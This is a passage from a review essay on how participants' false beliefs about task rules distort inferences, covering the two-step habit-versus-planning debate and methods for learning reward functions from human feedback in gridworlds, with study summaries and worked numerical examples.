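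The other simulated planner believed that one of the first symbols was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came after it. If left is unlucky, this planner mostly chooses right. A reward at blue, reached by the usual route, then increases right's lead by about 0.14. A reward at pink, reached by the rare route, reduces it by only about 0.01, because pink's value now counts almost equally towards both symbols (0.3 of it towards right, and half of 0.7, or 0.35, towards left). This planner also tends to repeat rewarded choices.

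Feher da Silva and Hare used the two standard methods to analyse 1,000 trials of simulated play, and both methods wrongly identified the planners as partly habit-like. The opposite mistake is also possible. In *A note on the analysis*, Feher da Silva and Hare fixed the chance of reward at 80% on one screen and 20% on the other, and simulated habit-like learners showed the interaction that normally indicates planning. The same first choice was better on every trial, so the learners came to favour it and were more likely to repeat it than the other choice.

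### Explaining everything with a story

The usual instructions give participants abstract symbols and probabilities. Feher da Silva and Hare instead wrote two stories, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, that explained the rare transitions. In the carpet story, participants first choose between two carpets labelled with the names of two mountains in an unfamiliar script. Each mountain has two lamps with genies inside, and a genie may give the participant a gold coin. The poster compares the fitted value of w with values from two earlier experiments.

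| Experiment | Participants | Lower quartile of w | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues, original task | 17 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Kool and colleagues, 2016 | 206 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Magic carpets | 21 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Spaceships | 24 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

With either story, the interaction was 5.9 times as large as in the data from Kool and colleagues (95% intervals of roughly 4.5 to 7.3).

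These are big differences, but the experiments differed in more than their instructions. Kool and colleagues, for example, recruited their participants on Mechanical Turk, and attentive participants would probably plan more whatever instructions they had read. The size of the interaction also depends on how consistently people choose, so part of the 5.9-fold increase could reflect more consistent choices. The weights are less affected by this. But when Feher da Silva and Hare looked at the effects of the four previous trials instead of one, the best-fitting hybrid model did not reproduce participants' choices in either of their tasks.

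Even with the stories, the median w was below 0.8, which researchers would usually interpret as some remaining habit. Feher da Silva and Hare tested this interpretation in the spaceship task, where different first screens could have the same meaning. A habit tied to one screen should have less influence when the next trial's first screen looks different. The reward effect was similar across such screens, so they attributed it to participants' wrong model of the task rather than to habit.

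### Telling people the rules after 900 trials

Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) changed what participants knew partway through an experiment. They used a simpler version of the task, with one option at each second stage and an 80% chance of the usual transition, and at first told participants nothing about its structure. Sixty-seven healthy volunteers played three sessions of 300 trials. By the third session, only ten of them qualified as planners on a statistical test.

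The researchers then explained the structure to 41 of the remaining 57, and everyone played another 300 trials. Of those 41, 21 now planned, compared with one of the 16 who were given no explanation. This is much better evidence that knowledge matters than a comparison between laboratories, because the same people changed their behaviour soon after the explanation. But the explanation had limits, since the test still did not identify the other 20 as planners.

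Earlier studies had found weaker planning in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In this study, they learned less about the task's structure from experience than healthy volunteers did. After the explanation, 15 of 41 who had not been planning began to, and the researchers found no significant deficit in their ability to use the information. At least some of the apparent weakness in planning may therefore come from difficulty discovering the rules.

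However, people can know a task's structure without using it to make choices. In the first session, the healthy volunteers took an average of 399 milliseconds to press the second key after a usual transition and 514 after a rare one. They had learned what to expect, but their choices showed no clear sign of it. In *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2020) also found that participants knew a task's structure but did not use it to plan their choices.

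### The case for two strategies

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues nevertheless doubt that wrong models explain the habit-like choices in their experiment. They fitted three kinds of planner with false beliefs to the data, and all three fit worse than the standard models. In the first session, participants' choices showed a reward effect of 1.17 and an interaction of 0.10, which was too small to distinguish from zero, whereas Feher da Silva and Hare's simulated planners showed a strong interaction. In the example above, the planner that discounts rare routes has a reward effect of 0.06 and an interaction of 0.10, and its reward effect cannot exceed its interaction at any positive learning rates.

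Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues add that rewards influenced choices from the start, before participants had much time to form a muddled model. That argument is weaker, because a person who has heard nothing about the structure could immediately assume that the first choice determines the chance of a reward. Someone who plans on that assumption will repeat rewarded choices just as a habit-like learner does, so researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues accept that their findings bear only indirectly on the original task, in which participants receive extensive instructions.

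An experiment in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar, 2022) is closer to that situation. Participants were told the task's structure, and the 26 people analysed still showed a strong reward effect as well as a strong interaction. This favours the mixed reading, although participants can misunderstand instructions even when they state the rules. In this experiment, the first stage used coloured shapes, and participants had to remember that the colour affected where they went but the shape did not.

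Doody and colleagues' results also suggest that people may learn in ways other than planning and habit. Participants' ratings of how rewarding the irrelevant shapes were depended on both the reward and the route. The researchers did not find this effect of the route when they left the structure unexplained. They conclude that when a reward arrives, people can use their knowledge of the structure to credit the choice that would usually have led there. People who learn this way would appear to plan ahead even if they did not.

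Other researchers still treat habit-like learning as real. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, report two experiments that support it, but they tested it against the explanation that people plan whole sequences of actions and did not test whether people have a wrong model. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found in *When models matter* that people shift between habit-like and model-based strategies depending on what the task demands.

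Both sides agree that better explanations lead to more planning. They disagree about whether any habit remains in people who fully understand the task, and the answer may depend on the version of the task. A better test would randomly assign recruits from one group to receive either the usual instructions or a full story, then record their choices and ask them what they believe about the task.

Some researchers have already changed their instructions. In *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a study of exercise and post-traumatic stress disorder, Crombie, Azar and colleagues (2023) adopted the magic-carpet story because of the argument about misunderstanding, and added a seven-question quiz and 25 practice trials. Even with these changes, the women with the disorder generally planned less than those without it, in a sample of 61. That makes misunderstanding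 a less likely explanation for the difference, but a quiz before the task can't show what participants believed 200 trials later.

### When half the participants could not say what they were judging

Few of these experiments measured how many people misunderstood the instructions. König-Kersting (2024), in *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, did so for a much simpler task. Participants on Mechanical Turk imagined someone with $10 who could give any whole number of dollars to another person, and they rated how socially appropriate each amount was. In the standard method, participants earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one. Under the original instructions, they are supposed to state their own beliefs but are paid for predicting other people's answers, so a participant could easily be unsure which to do.

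König-Kersting ran two experiments with 1,228 people in total, using six versions of the instructions. After the ratings in the first experiment, 52% could say whether they had been asked for their own view or for most people's, and 44% knew how their pay was determined. The second experiment also asked these two questions before the task, and participants had to answer them correctly to continue. When asked again after the task, 69% answered each question correctly.

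The first result looks even worse after accounting for guessing. The question about the task had two possible answers and the one about pay had three, so participants who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time on the task question and 33% on the pay question.

| | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment | Knew the answer, if everyone else guessed (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|
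| What to judge | 52% | 69% | 5%, 38% |
| How pay was determined | 44% | 69% | 16%, 54% |

The last column is a rough lower estimate. If confusing wording led some people to confidently choose the wrong answer, fewer of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Some participants may also have understood the instructions at first and forgotten them by the end, although the session took only about six minutes.

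Clearer wording helped about as much as the extra questions. With the original wording, 47% of participants in the first experiment knew what to judge, compared with 63% when participants were consistently asked in the instructions what most people would think. In the second experiment, the figures were 62% and 79%. The clearer wording did not help participants understand their pay in the first experiment, where 38% answered the question about it correctly, compared with 53% with the original wording.

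The ratings hardly differed between people who answered correctly and people who did not. König-Kersting suggests that this is because people's own views about sharing $10 are close to what they think others believe, and warns against concluding that comprehension does not matter. One result from the first experiment hints that it did matter, since the clearer wording changed the ratings of gifts of $0 to $3, but not among participants who understood how they were paid. In the delivery grid, too, participants who misread the objective can act much like those who understood it.

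### From the two-step task to gridworlds

Researchers who fit models of judgement to gridworld feedback could make the mistake at issue in the two-step dispute. In the earlier street example, a participant who judges by regret but believes that a van can't pass a roadblock will choose the path with the higher partial return. A researcher who assumes that the participant knows the rules will count the answer as evidence that people judge by partial return, much as psychologists may have counted planning by confused participants as habit. False beliefs can therefore change which model fits best, as well as lower β when a researcher pools people with different beliefs. Researchers can check for this by repeating the experiment with rewritten instructions and fitting the models again. If the best-fitting model changes, the original result was at least partly due to the wording of the instructions.

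The argument about habit does not apply to the delivery grid. In the two-step task, people choose for their own reward and see the result of every choice, so rewards can strengthen a habit. Participants in the delivery grid judge a van's paths for a fixed payment and receive no reward for individual answers.

Without results, gridworld participants also have less chance to discover a mistake while giving feedback. Most of Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' volunteers had not begun to plan after 900 trials, each of which showed a result, so another 40 or 50 comparisons without results are unlikely to correct a false belief. Practice in a gridworld may correct more mistakes, because many of its rules involve no chance. A participant has to see many trips to learn that a carpet goes to the wrong mountain 30% of the time, but only has to drive the van into a house once to learn that the van stays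 where it is.

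## Fitting a model of the participant: noise levels and beliefs

If participants still hold a false belief after instructions and practice, a researcher can try to account for it by giving the reward learner a more realistic model of the participant. To explain answers that look wrong, the model has to let something vary, such as how noisy people's choices are, how they plan, or what they believe about the dynamics.

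### Adjusting the noise level

Researchers often leave β at 1 or use the same value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) fitted β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. In a calibration phase, a participant gives feedback under a reward function that the learner has been given. The learner finds the β that makes this feedback most likely, then uses that β to infer an unknown reward function from new feedback.

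Ghosal and colleagues first simulated people in a ten-by-ten grid with tiles of four colours, each with its own reward. The simulated people gave five pieces of feedback on each of four calibration rewards, then five on the reward the learner had to estimate. When the simulated people chose according to the Boltzmann model, the fitted β worked almost as well as the true one, and much better than a β of 1 if their choices were very noisy.

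Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. A high β makes the learner treat each answer as nearly certain to be correct, so one mistake counts heavily against the true reward. If a participant picks a path that is 4 points worse, the probability of that answer under the true reward is 12% at β = 0.5, 1.8% at β = 1 and 0.03% at β = 2.

Fitting β also helped with some biases that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe. One group of simulated people was shortsighted, and another paid too much attention to the most intense moments of a path. When the simulated people had both biases, the agent lost 37% of the possible improvement over random behaviour with β set to 1, 11% with a fitted β, and 5% with an exact model of the biases.

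Fitting β did not help with optimism about the chance of good outcomes, the simulated bias closest to misunderstanding a gridworld. The optimists' best-fitting β varied with the reward function, so a value fitted during calibration was a poor estimate for the next task. When the optimism was extreme, the Boltzmann model did not match the behaviour well under any reward function the researchers tried.

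The cliff example shows how a fitted β is affected when some participants misunderstand the rules. Suppose, as before, that everyone chooses consistently but 30% of participants believe the agent slips on each edge tile a third of the time. On every calibration map, the better path scores 4 points more than the alternative. The learner then uses new answers on the original map to estimate w, the reward for stepping on an edge tile, which is actually 0.

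| Calibration maps | β | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|
| None (β fixed at 1) | 1 | −1.05 |
| No map has edge tiles | No upper limit | −1.33 |
| Half have edge tiles | 0.43 | −0.68 |
| All have edge tiles | 0.21 | 0 |

Calibrating on maps without edge tiles makes the estimate worse than no calibration, because everyone answers correctly there and the learner is fitted as though people don't make mistakes. Calibrating on maps just like the original removes the error on that map, but not on others. If the detour lowers the score by 10 points instead of 4, the believers still take it, and a learner with a β of 0.21 estimates w at −2.

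Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to a person's feedback on the other four. Demonstrations were hard to give because the agent moved six times a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the participant didn't press a key. According to an appendix to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the fitted β improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values may overstate the evidence if the tests treated the trials as independent.

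The participants probably rarely misunderstood the task, because they could practise as much as they liked and ask questions, and the screen showed the reward for each colour throughout. Time pressure probably caused most of their poor demonstrations, and it is reasonable to describe such slips as noise.

The appendix also suggests that a robot could ask a misinformed person to compare finished trajectories instead of demonstrating the task, because false beliefs about the dynamics wouldn't affect the answers. This works only if people ignore what would happen after the trajectories end. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six types of feedback, including ratings, in the same framework, and a false belief could affect each differently.

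### Learning how people plan

A learner could try to infer a person's whole way of planning instead of adjusting one number for noise. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline. A learner that models only noise can't infer that the student underestimated the work.

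Behaviour alone can't separate rewards from planning, so Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in all similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person plans nearly optimally or that the learner knows the person's rewards in some of the tasks.

Their learner used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. When the rewards for some tasks were given, the learner trained the network to reproduce the person's behaviour in those tasks. It then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in the other tasks until the network's output matched the person's behaviour there. When no rewards were given, it first trained the network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

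Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 12 kinds of simulated people in grids of 14 by 14 cells. Some overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result (overconfident), and others underestimated it (underconfident). The table shows what percentage of the maximum reward an agent earned using the learned rewards.

| Simulated person | Assume perfect planning | Assume Boltzmann noise | Learn planning, some rewards known | Learn planning, no rewards known |
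|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 kinds | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Overconfident and noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Underconfident and noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |

On average, learning how people plan worked better than either fixed assumption. But for people with wrong beliefs about probabilities, it was often worse than the more suitable assumption, and at most about two points better. Its main advantage was that the researcher didn't have to know in advance whether the person was noisy.

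The network also planned less accurately than an exact calculation. For a person who planned perfectly, exact planning gave 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network gave 86.9% even when it was given some of the rewards. That loss is larger than the average gain from learning people's biases, though better networks may have reduced it since 2019.

The method also needed a lot of data. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations, all from people with the same bias. A gridworld study with a few dozen participants can't supply nearly that many, and its participants may well have false beliefs that differ from person to person.

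### Estimating what people believe about the rules

A learner needs less data if it assumes that people plan sensibly and may be wrong only about the dynamics. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, designed an algorithm that estimates a person's internal model in three steps:

1. Record what the person does in several tasks whose goals the learner knows.
2. Find the dynamics under which these actions would have been nearly the best way to reach the goals.
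3. Use those dynamics, instead of the true ones, to interpret what the person does in tasks whose goals the learner doesn't know.

The second step uses a version of the Boltzmann model that scores single actions:

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / sum over all actions a′ of e^(Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) = average, under T_H, of [reward + γ × V(s′)]

Here Q(s, a) is how good the person thinks action a is in state s, and s′ is the state they expect to reach. V(s′) is the value of that state, which the algorithm calculates from the Q values there. The rewards are known, so the algorithm can search for the internal model T_H that makes the recorded actions most likely. It doesn't need data on where the actions led, because it estimates where the person expected them to lead.

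To infer what a person believes each key does, the learner needs to observe them pursuing more than one known goal. If they head for only one cell, every action is consistent with a belief that all keys lead straight to that cell. With several goals, this explanation fails because the same key would have to lead to different places. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the internal model to next states that the agent could actually reach from its current position.

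The algorithm was tested on simulated people in a seven-by-seven grid, where any of the 49 cells could be the target. Some of these people mixed up the controls in the same way everywhere, believing, for example, that the "left" key moved them down. Others had different mix-ups in different parts of the grid. The algorithm had 1,000 demonstrations for each known goal. Its estimates became more accurate as the number of known goals increased, and they were much better when the mix-up was the same everywhere.

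Reddy and colleagues then used the estimated dynamics to learn rewards from people whose mix-up was the same everywhere. A standard method failed when it assumed the true dynamics, but learned accurate rewards when given the estimated internal model. A method that estimated rewards and dynamics together did better than random but much worse than the three-step algorithm.

In their human study, twelve people played *Lunar Lander* while a program used the estimated internal model to work out where each player was trying to go and steer the spacecraft there. Players landed successfully much more often with this help and crashed much less often. But the study did not try to learn any player's reward function, so it provides no direct evidence that the method recovers what people want.

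The players behaved as if they underestimated gravity, as did Hong and colleagues' players, and the algorithm inferred that they expected a slower game. They may have believed this, or they may have known the speed but been unable to react in time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know the true dynamics may still plan with a simpler model. The help also reduced the average speed by 30%, which could have made the game easier whatever the players believed.

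For each new player, the program used an internal model that it had estimated from the previous players combined. This works if everyone makes the same mistake, as they may with gravity. If 30% of participants in a gridworld think the ground is slippery, a combined model would describe neither them nor the other 70%.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, tried to do without known goals. (Zhang is also one of the researchers behind the Elfie experiment.) Their method estimates a person's rewards and internal model together, from ratings of a robot's behaviour. It assumes that a person works out how the robot ought to behave, given what they want and what they think its actions do, and then rates how well the robot matches:

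rating = highest rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability of one of the robot's n actions under the behaviour the person expects. Suppose the highest rating is 5 and the robot makes three moves, with probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The product is 0.064 and its cube root is 0.4, so the predicted rating is 2. The method adjusts its estimates of the rewards and beliefs until the predicted ratings are close to the real ones.

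Gong and Zhang tested this in a seven-by-seven grid with a reward of 5 in one corner and a penalty of 5 in another. Some simulated people believed that up and down were reversed, and others had all four directions mixed up. The numbers below are distances between the learned and true rewards, so smaller is better.

| Method | Up and down reversed | All directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate beliefs and rewards together | 12.17 | 12.61 |
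| Adapted version of an earlier joint method | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| Gong and Zhang's method, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.32 | 28.02 |

The two methods that assumed correct beliefs learned the opposite of what the simulated people wanted. Suppose someone wants a robot to go to the top of the grid but thinks its "down" action moves it up. They will give high ratings when the robot chooses "down". A learner that assumes they know the controls will infer that they want the robot at the bottom.

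The joint method also has trouble here, because a person who wants the bottom and knows the controls would approve of the same action. The method can only tell these two people apart by small differences in how strongly they favour the action in different cells, or by its starting assumptions. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that the solution is not unique. They also assume that the belief stays fixed, but a real person who watched the robot choose "down" and move down would probably notice the mistake quickly.

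The human study was about a coffee-delivery robot, not a gridworld. Participants rated seven demonstrations in which a robot fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. It could use an umbrella to stay dry but might then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a robot on wheels, and 12 people in each group gave valid responses. Before the demonstrations, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

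| Question | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with the umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

In the researchers' simulation, the humanoid was less likely to spill the coffee, the opposite of what participants believed. From the ratings alone, the joint method inferred that the humanoid group expected more spills and cared more about the robot getting wet, which matched their answers. When Gong and Zhang made the method assume that participants' beliefs were correct, it inferred that the humanoid group cared less about the robot getting wet.

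This is weak evidence from real people that ignoring a belief can reverse an inferred preference. The comparison involved only 24 people, and guessing both directions at random would be right a quarter of the time. The robot's appearance changed what people wanted as well as what they believed, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the belief.

Joint estimation is easier if the learner knows which kinds of mistake are possible. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that looks for food in two boxes. The animal knew how the task worked but had some of the numbers wrong, believing, for example, that food appeared in one box with a probability of 0.20 per time step when the true figure was 0.15. The method recovered both the wrong numbers and the penalties the animal assigned to moving and opening a box. In a gridworld, this approach might suit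 participants who misjudge the chance of slipping. It would not help with someone who thinks a van can't pass a roadblock, unless the researcher had included that belief among the possibilities.

### Separating goals from expectations about the future

When people compare short segments, the learner may not need to estimate the whole internal model. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge a segment by its bootstrapped return:

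score = sum of the rewards in the segment + V(final state)

V is the reward the participant expects after the segment ends, whether or not the expectation is correct. The learner estimates the rewards and V separately, so a mistaken expectation can account for an odd choice without changing the estimated rewards.

In the street example, the left path (partial return −3) ended beside a roadblock, and the right path (−2) led away from the destination. Suppose a participant believes that the van can't pass the roadblock and would have to drive back along the street and take a detour. They therefore expect only 30 points from the end of the left path, but 35 from the end of the right path. Adding the partial returns gives scores of 27 for the left path and 33 for the right, so they choose the right. A learner that uses regret and the true dynamics would have to change its estimate of the rewards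 to explain this choice. A learner that uses bootstrapped return can lower V at the end of the left path instead.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned rewards express the participant's goals under two conditions:

- Some reward function describes the participant's preferences between complete futures.
- The participant prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the complete future they imagine after it.

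The future a participant imagines can be wrong, but they must imagine the same rules and behaviour after every segment and must not expect any segment to affect the future permanently. Someone who thinks a van stays stuck for ever after hitting a house would violate this condition.

The learner also needs enough answers to estimate both V and the rewards. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. The learner recovered the same rewards from both people, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Knox and colleagues' delivery-grid dataset has 1,812 comparisons. Learning was faster when both segments ended in the same cell, because V is then the same for both and doesn't affect the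 choice.

The result also depends on participants judging moves by the outcomes they see. Suppose an animation shows a robot trying to leave the grid but staying in place. A participant who thinks the grid wraps around may accept that the robot did not move, or may still credit it with taking a shortcut to the opposite side. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people judge moves by where they believe they lead, even the bootstrapped-return model can learn the wrong rewards.

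For the same reason, bootstrapped return doesn't solve the problem in the cliff example. Both paths end at the goal, so V is the same for both. The false belief is about what happens along the way, so the learner would again infer that people dislike edge tiles. The method suits finished segments with visible outcomes, but it can't correct for beliefs about planned routes like Elfie's.

### When the participant has misread the goal

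Several of these methods work only if the participant has understood some of the goals. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. If a participant has misunderstood the goal, a method that corrects for misunderstood dynamics can make the result worse.

Suppose a van is in the middle of a straight street, with a red marker showing its destination at the left end. The participant knows how the controls work but mistakes the marker for a warning sign, so they drive right. Reddy and colleagues' algorithm assumes that the participant wants to reach the marker, so the natural explanation is that they believe left and right are reversed. In the next task, the participant drives right to get a coin, and the algorithm infers that they were trying to go left. A standard method without calibration would have inferred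 the goal of the second task correctly.

The other methods would probably go wrong in different ways.

| Method | Likely conclusion about someone who avoids the destination |
|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | They choose almost at random, so their feedback means little |
| Shah and colleagues, with some rewards known | They plan badly and head away from what they want |
| Reddy and colleagues | They have the controls reversed |
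| Gong and Zhang | They have the controls reversed or dislike the destination, depending on the starting assumptions |
| Marklund and Van Roy | They dislike the destination |

The last conclusion accurately describes what this participant wanted during the session, though it would score badly against the rewards the experimenters meant to teach.

How much this matters depends on the task. The *Lunar Lander* players gave an average of 6.42 out of 7 when asked whether they understood how to complete the task, but only 4.58 when asked whether they intuitively understood the physics. Calibrating on known goals is reasonable in a game like that, but riskier in a gridworld where participants have to learn what every symbol means. Showing the rewards on the screen throughout, as Ghosal and colleagues did, should help.

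Using several known goals helps distinguish misunderstandings only if the goals look different. If the same red marker indicates the goal on every map, someone who thinks it is a warning will avoid it every time, just as someone with reversed controls would. If the goals have different symbols, the person with reversed controls will go wrong on every map, while the person who misreads the red marker will go wrong only on maps where it appears.

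### Data that could separate the explanations

A prediction question asks what will happen next, such as "Where will the van be after you press left?" The answer depends on the participant's internal model but not on what they want. A learner could therefore combine predictions with choices:

P(all answers) = P(choices | R, β, T_H) × P(predictions | T_H)

The last term doesn't include the reward function R, so misreading the goal can't distort inferences about the participant's beliefs drawn from the predictions. The driver who took the marker for a warning would correctly predict that "left" moves the van left, which rules out a belief that the controls were reversed.

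A few predictions can be very informative about a participant's beliefs. Suppose 30% of participants believe that a van can't pass a roadblock, and each participant gives an answer that contradicts their belief 10% of the time. If a participant twice predicts that the van will fail to pass, the chance that they hold the belief rises from 30% to 97%. This calculation assumes that errors in the two answers are independent, which they would not be if the participant had misunderstood the question.

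Prediction questions still don't distinguish a dislike of edge tiles from a misread objective. Maps can, if the two explanations lead to different choices on them. Suppose three people take the far path past the cliff, each for a different reason. The researcher asks each person how often Elfie would fall if she stepped onto edge tiles 30 times. Each person then chooses between two safe paths, one five steps long and the other nine, and then between the original paths on a map where a fall deducts only 1 point and doesn't end the walk.

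| Reason for taking the far path | Predicted falls | Two safe paths | Harmless falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes edge tiles slip a third of the time | 10 | Five steps | Near path |
| Strongly dislikes edge tiles | 0 | Five steps | Far path |
| Thinks that every step earns a point | 0 | Nine steps | Far path |

No two rows are the same, so the three answers together identify the reason. This works only for reasons the researcher has thought of, and a participant may have more than one.

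Researchers could also ask people directly what they believe. Gong and Zhang did this before collecting ratings, but they used the answers to check their results and did not give them to the learner. The slipping ratings in the Elfie experiment could also serve as data for a model, but asking how many times out of 30 Elfie would fall would give a number that can go straight into the formula.

Any of these questions could also change the beliefs it is meant to measure, since someone asked to predict what happens at a roadblock may start to wonder about it. A researcher could check for this by asking a random half of the participants the questions before they give feedback and the rest afterwards. If the two halves give different feedback, the questions probably influenced it.

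A participant may also predict correctly but not use that knowledge when choosing, as the two-step task showed. A learner that took T_H from the predictions and assumed the participant planned with it could then misread the choices again. To detect this, the researcher could fit the model without some of the choices and test whether the participant's predictions help to forecast them.

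## What training, comprehension checks and exclusion rules do to the data

Researchers can try to make participants fit the model instead of changing the model to fit them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery grid in experiments published in 2025 and revised in April 2026. They wanted people to judge paths by the score the learning method assumes, either partial return or regret. They were not trying to correct misunderstandings, but their exclusion records suggest that training can change who passes a comprehension check.

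### Three ways to change how people judge paths

In one experiment, the screen showed some participants the partial return of each path and others the regret, while a control group saw only the paths. After exclusions, these groups had 39, 43 and 42 people respectively. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the displayed scores. They meant the experiment as a proof of concept, since a real system can't display scores from a reward function it hasn't learned yet.

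In another experiment, ten people learned to calculate partial return, described to them as the "score so far", ten learned to calculate regret, and ten controls learned only the rules of the grid. The regret group also learned to work out how much more the van could earn from its final cell and add this to the score so far. Both paths in a pair started in the same cell, so the path with the higher total always had the lower regret. The trained groups practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12. For their real answers, they had to say which path had the higher score of the kind they had learned, rather than which they preferred, so their answers were closer to calculations than to preferences.

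The third experiment changed only the wording of the question and had nine people per group. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the path with the better target score. It also includes a follow-up in which people took the lessons in the delivery grid and then judged paths in a new grid.

| Intervention | Target score | Control group | Intervention group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
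| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Lessons | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Lessons, then a new grid | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reworded question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing participants the scores and teaching participants about the scores both worked, whether the target was partial return or regret. Rewording the question had a significant effect only when the target was partial return. In a further experiment on the grid with tunnels, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider where the van ended up, including by luck. The answers instead moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, so researchers can't assume that participants will read a question as intended.

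The significance tests probably overstate the evidence from the smaller experiments, because they treat each answer as independent even though each person gave about 50. If answers from the same person have a correlation of just 0.05, then 500 answers from ten people contain about as much information as 145 independent ones.

Closer agreement with the target model usually improved the learned reward, but rewards learned from the group taught partial return led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of partial return. Participants who follow that model more closely give answers with the same weakness. When two paths have the same number of moves, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which path scores higher, but it can change the van's best behavior from finishing quickly to driving forever.

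### Did the lessons only teach people the rewards?

The trained groups spent longer thinking about points than the controls did, so they may have learned the point values better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that everyone in the final data had passed a quiz on the rules. Passing is weak evidence against this explanation, because someone who thought that a sheep earned a reward could still pass, as in Knox and colleagues' study.

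Their other reply is stronger. Of all the groups, the partial-return group gave answers that fitted partial return best, and the regret group gave answers that fitted regret best. If a group had only learned the prices better, its answers should have fitted both partial return and regret better than the other groups' did. So the lessons must have taught people something about how to judge paths.

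The regret lessons may also have taught participants the prices in the grid. The regret group's answers appear to have fitted partial return better than the control group's did, as one would expect if the lessons also improved people's knowledge of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues accept that better knowledge could account for part of the lessons' effect, but expect that part to be small.

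### Why regret lessons did not carry over to a new grid

In the follow-up, participants took the same lessons and then learned a second grid, in which a spaceship travels to Earth. An ordinary move subtracted 5 points, a move through an asteroid field subtracted 15, and the worst ending subtracted 100. People taught partial return applied it well in the new grid, but those taught regret followed it no more closely than the controls did.

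The researchers suspect fatigue. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 and the partial-return group at 1.2. The regret group also rated their ability to work out the score lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. But 2.4 is still near the easy end, so the difficulty of calculating regret on an unfamiliar map may be a better explanation. Participants may also have mixed up the two sets of point values. A coin cancels the penalty for a white road in the delivery grid, but a gold nugget in space adds only 3 points to a move that loses 5.

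There was also less room for improvement, because 72.9% of the controls' answers already matched regret. Even so, the regret group's answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the controls' did.

### Exclusions by condition

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded people who had a low quiz score or preferred a path that hit a sheep. In the lesson and question experiments, they replaced each excluded person with a new recruit, who was given the same pairs of paths. The final groups were therefore equal in size, even though some took many more recruits to fill.

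| Experiment | Group | Recruited | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | Control | 19 | 9 (47%) |
| | Partial return | 19 | 9 (47%) |
| | Regret | 11 | 1 (9%) |
| Reworded question | Control | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| | Partial return | 18 | 9 (50%) |
| | Regret | 22 | 13 (59%) |

In the question experiment, the researchers could not find a tenth person for the regret group who passed. They worried that the participant pool was changing, so they settled for nine people in every group. A data-management error destroyed the exclusion records for the experiment that showed scores on the screen, so the number of people excluded from it is unknown.

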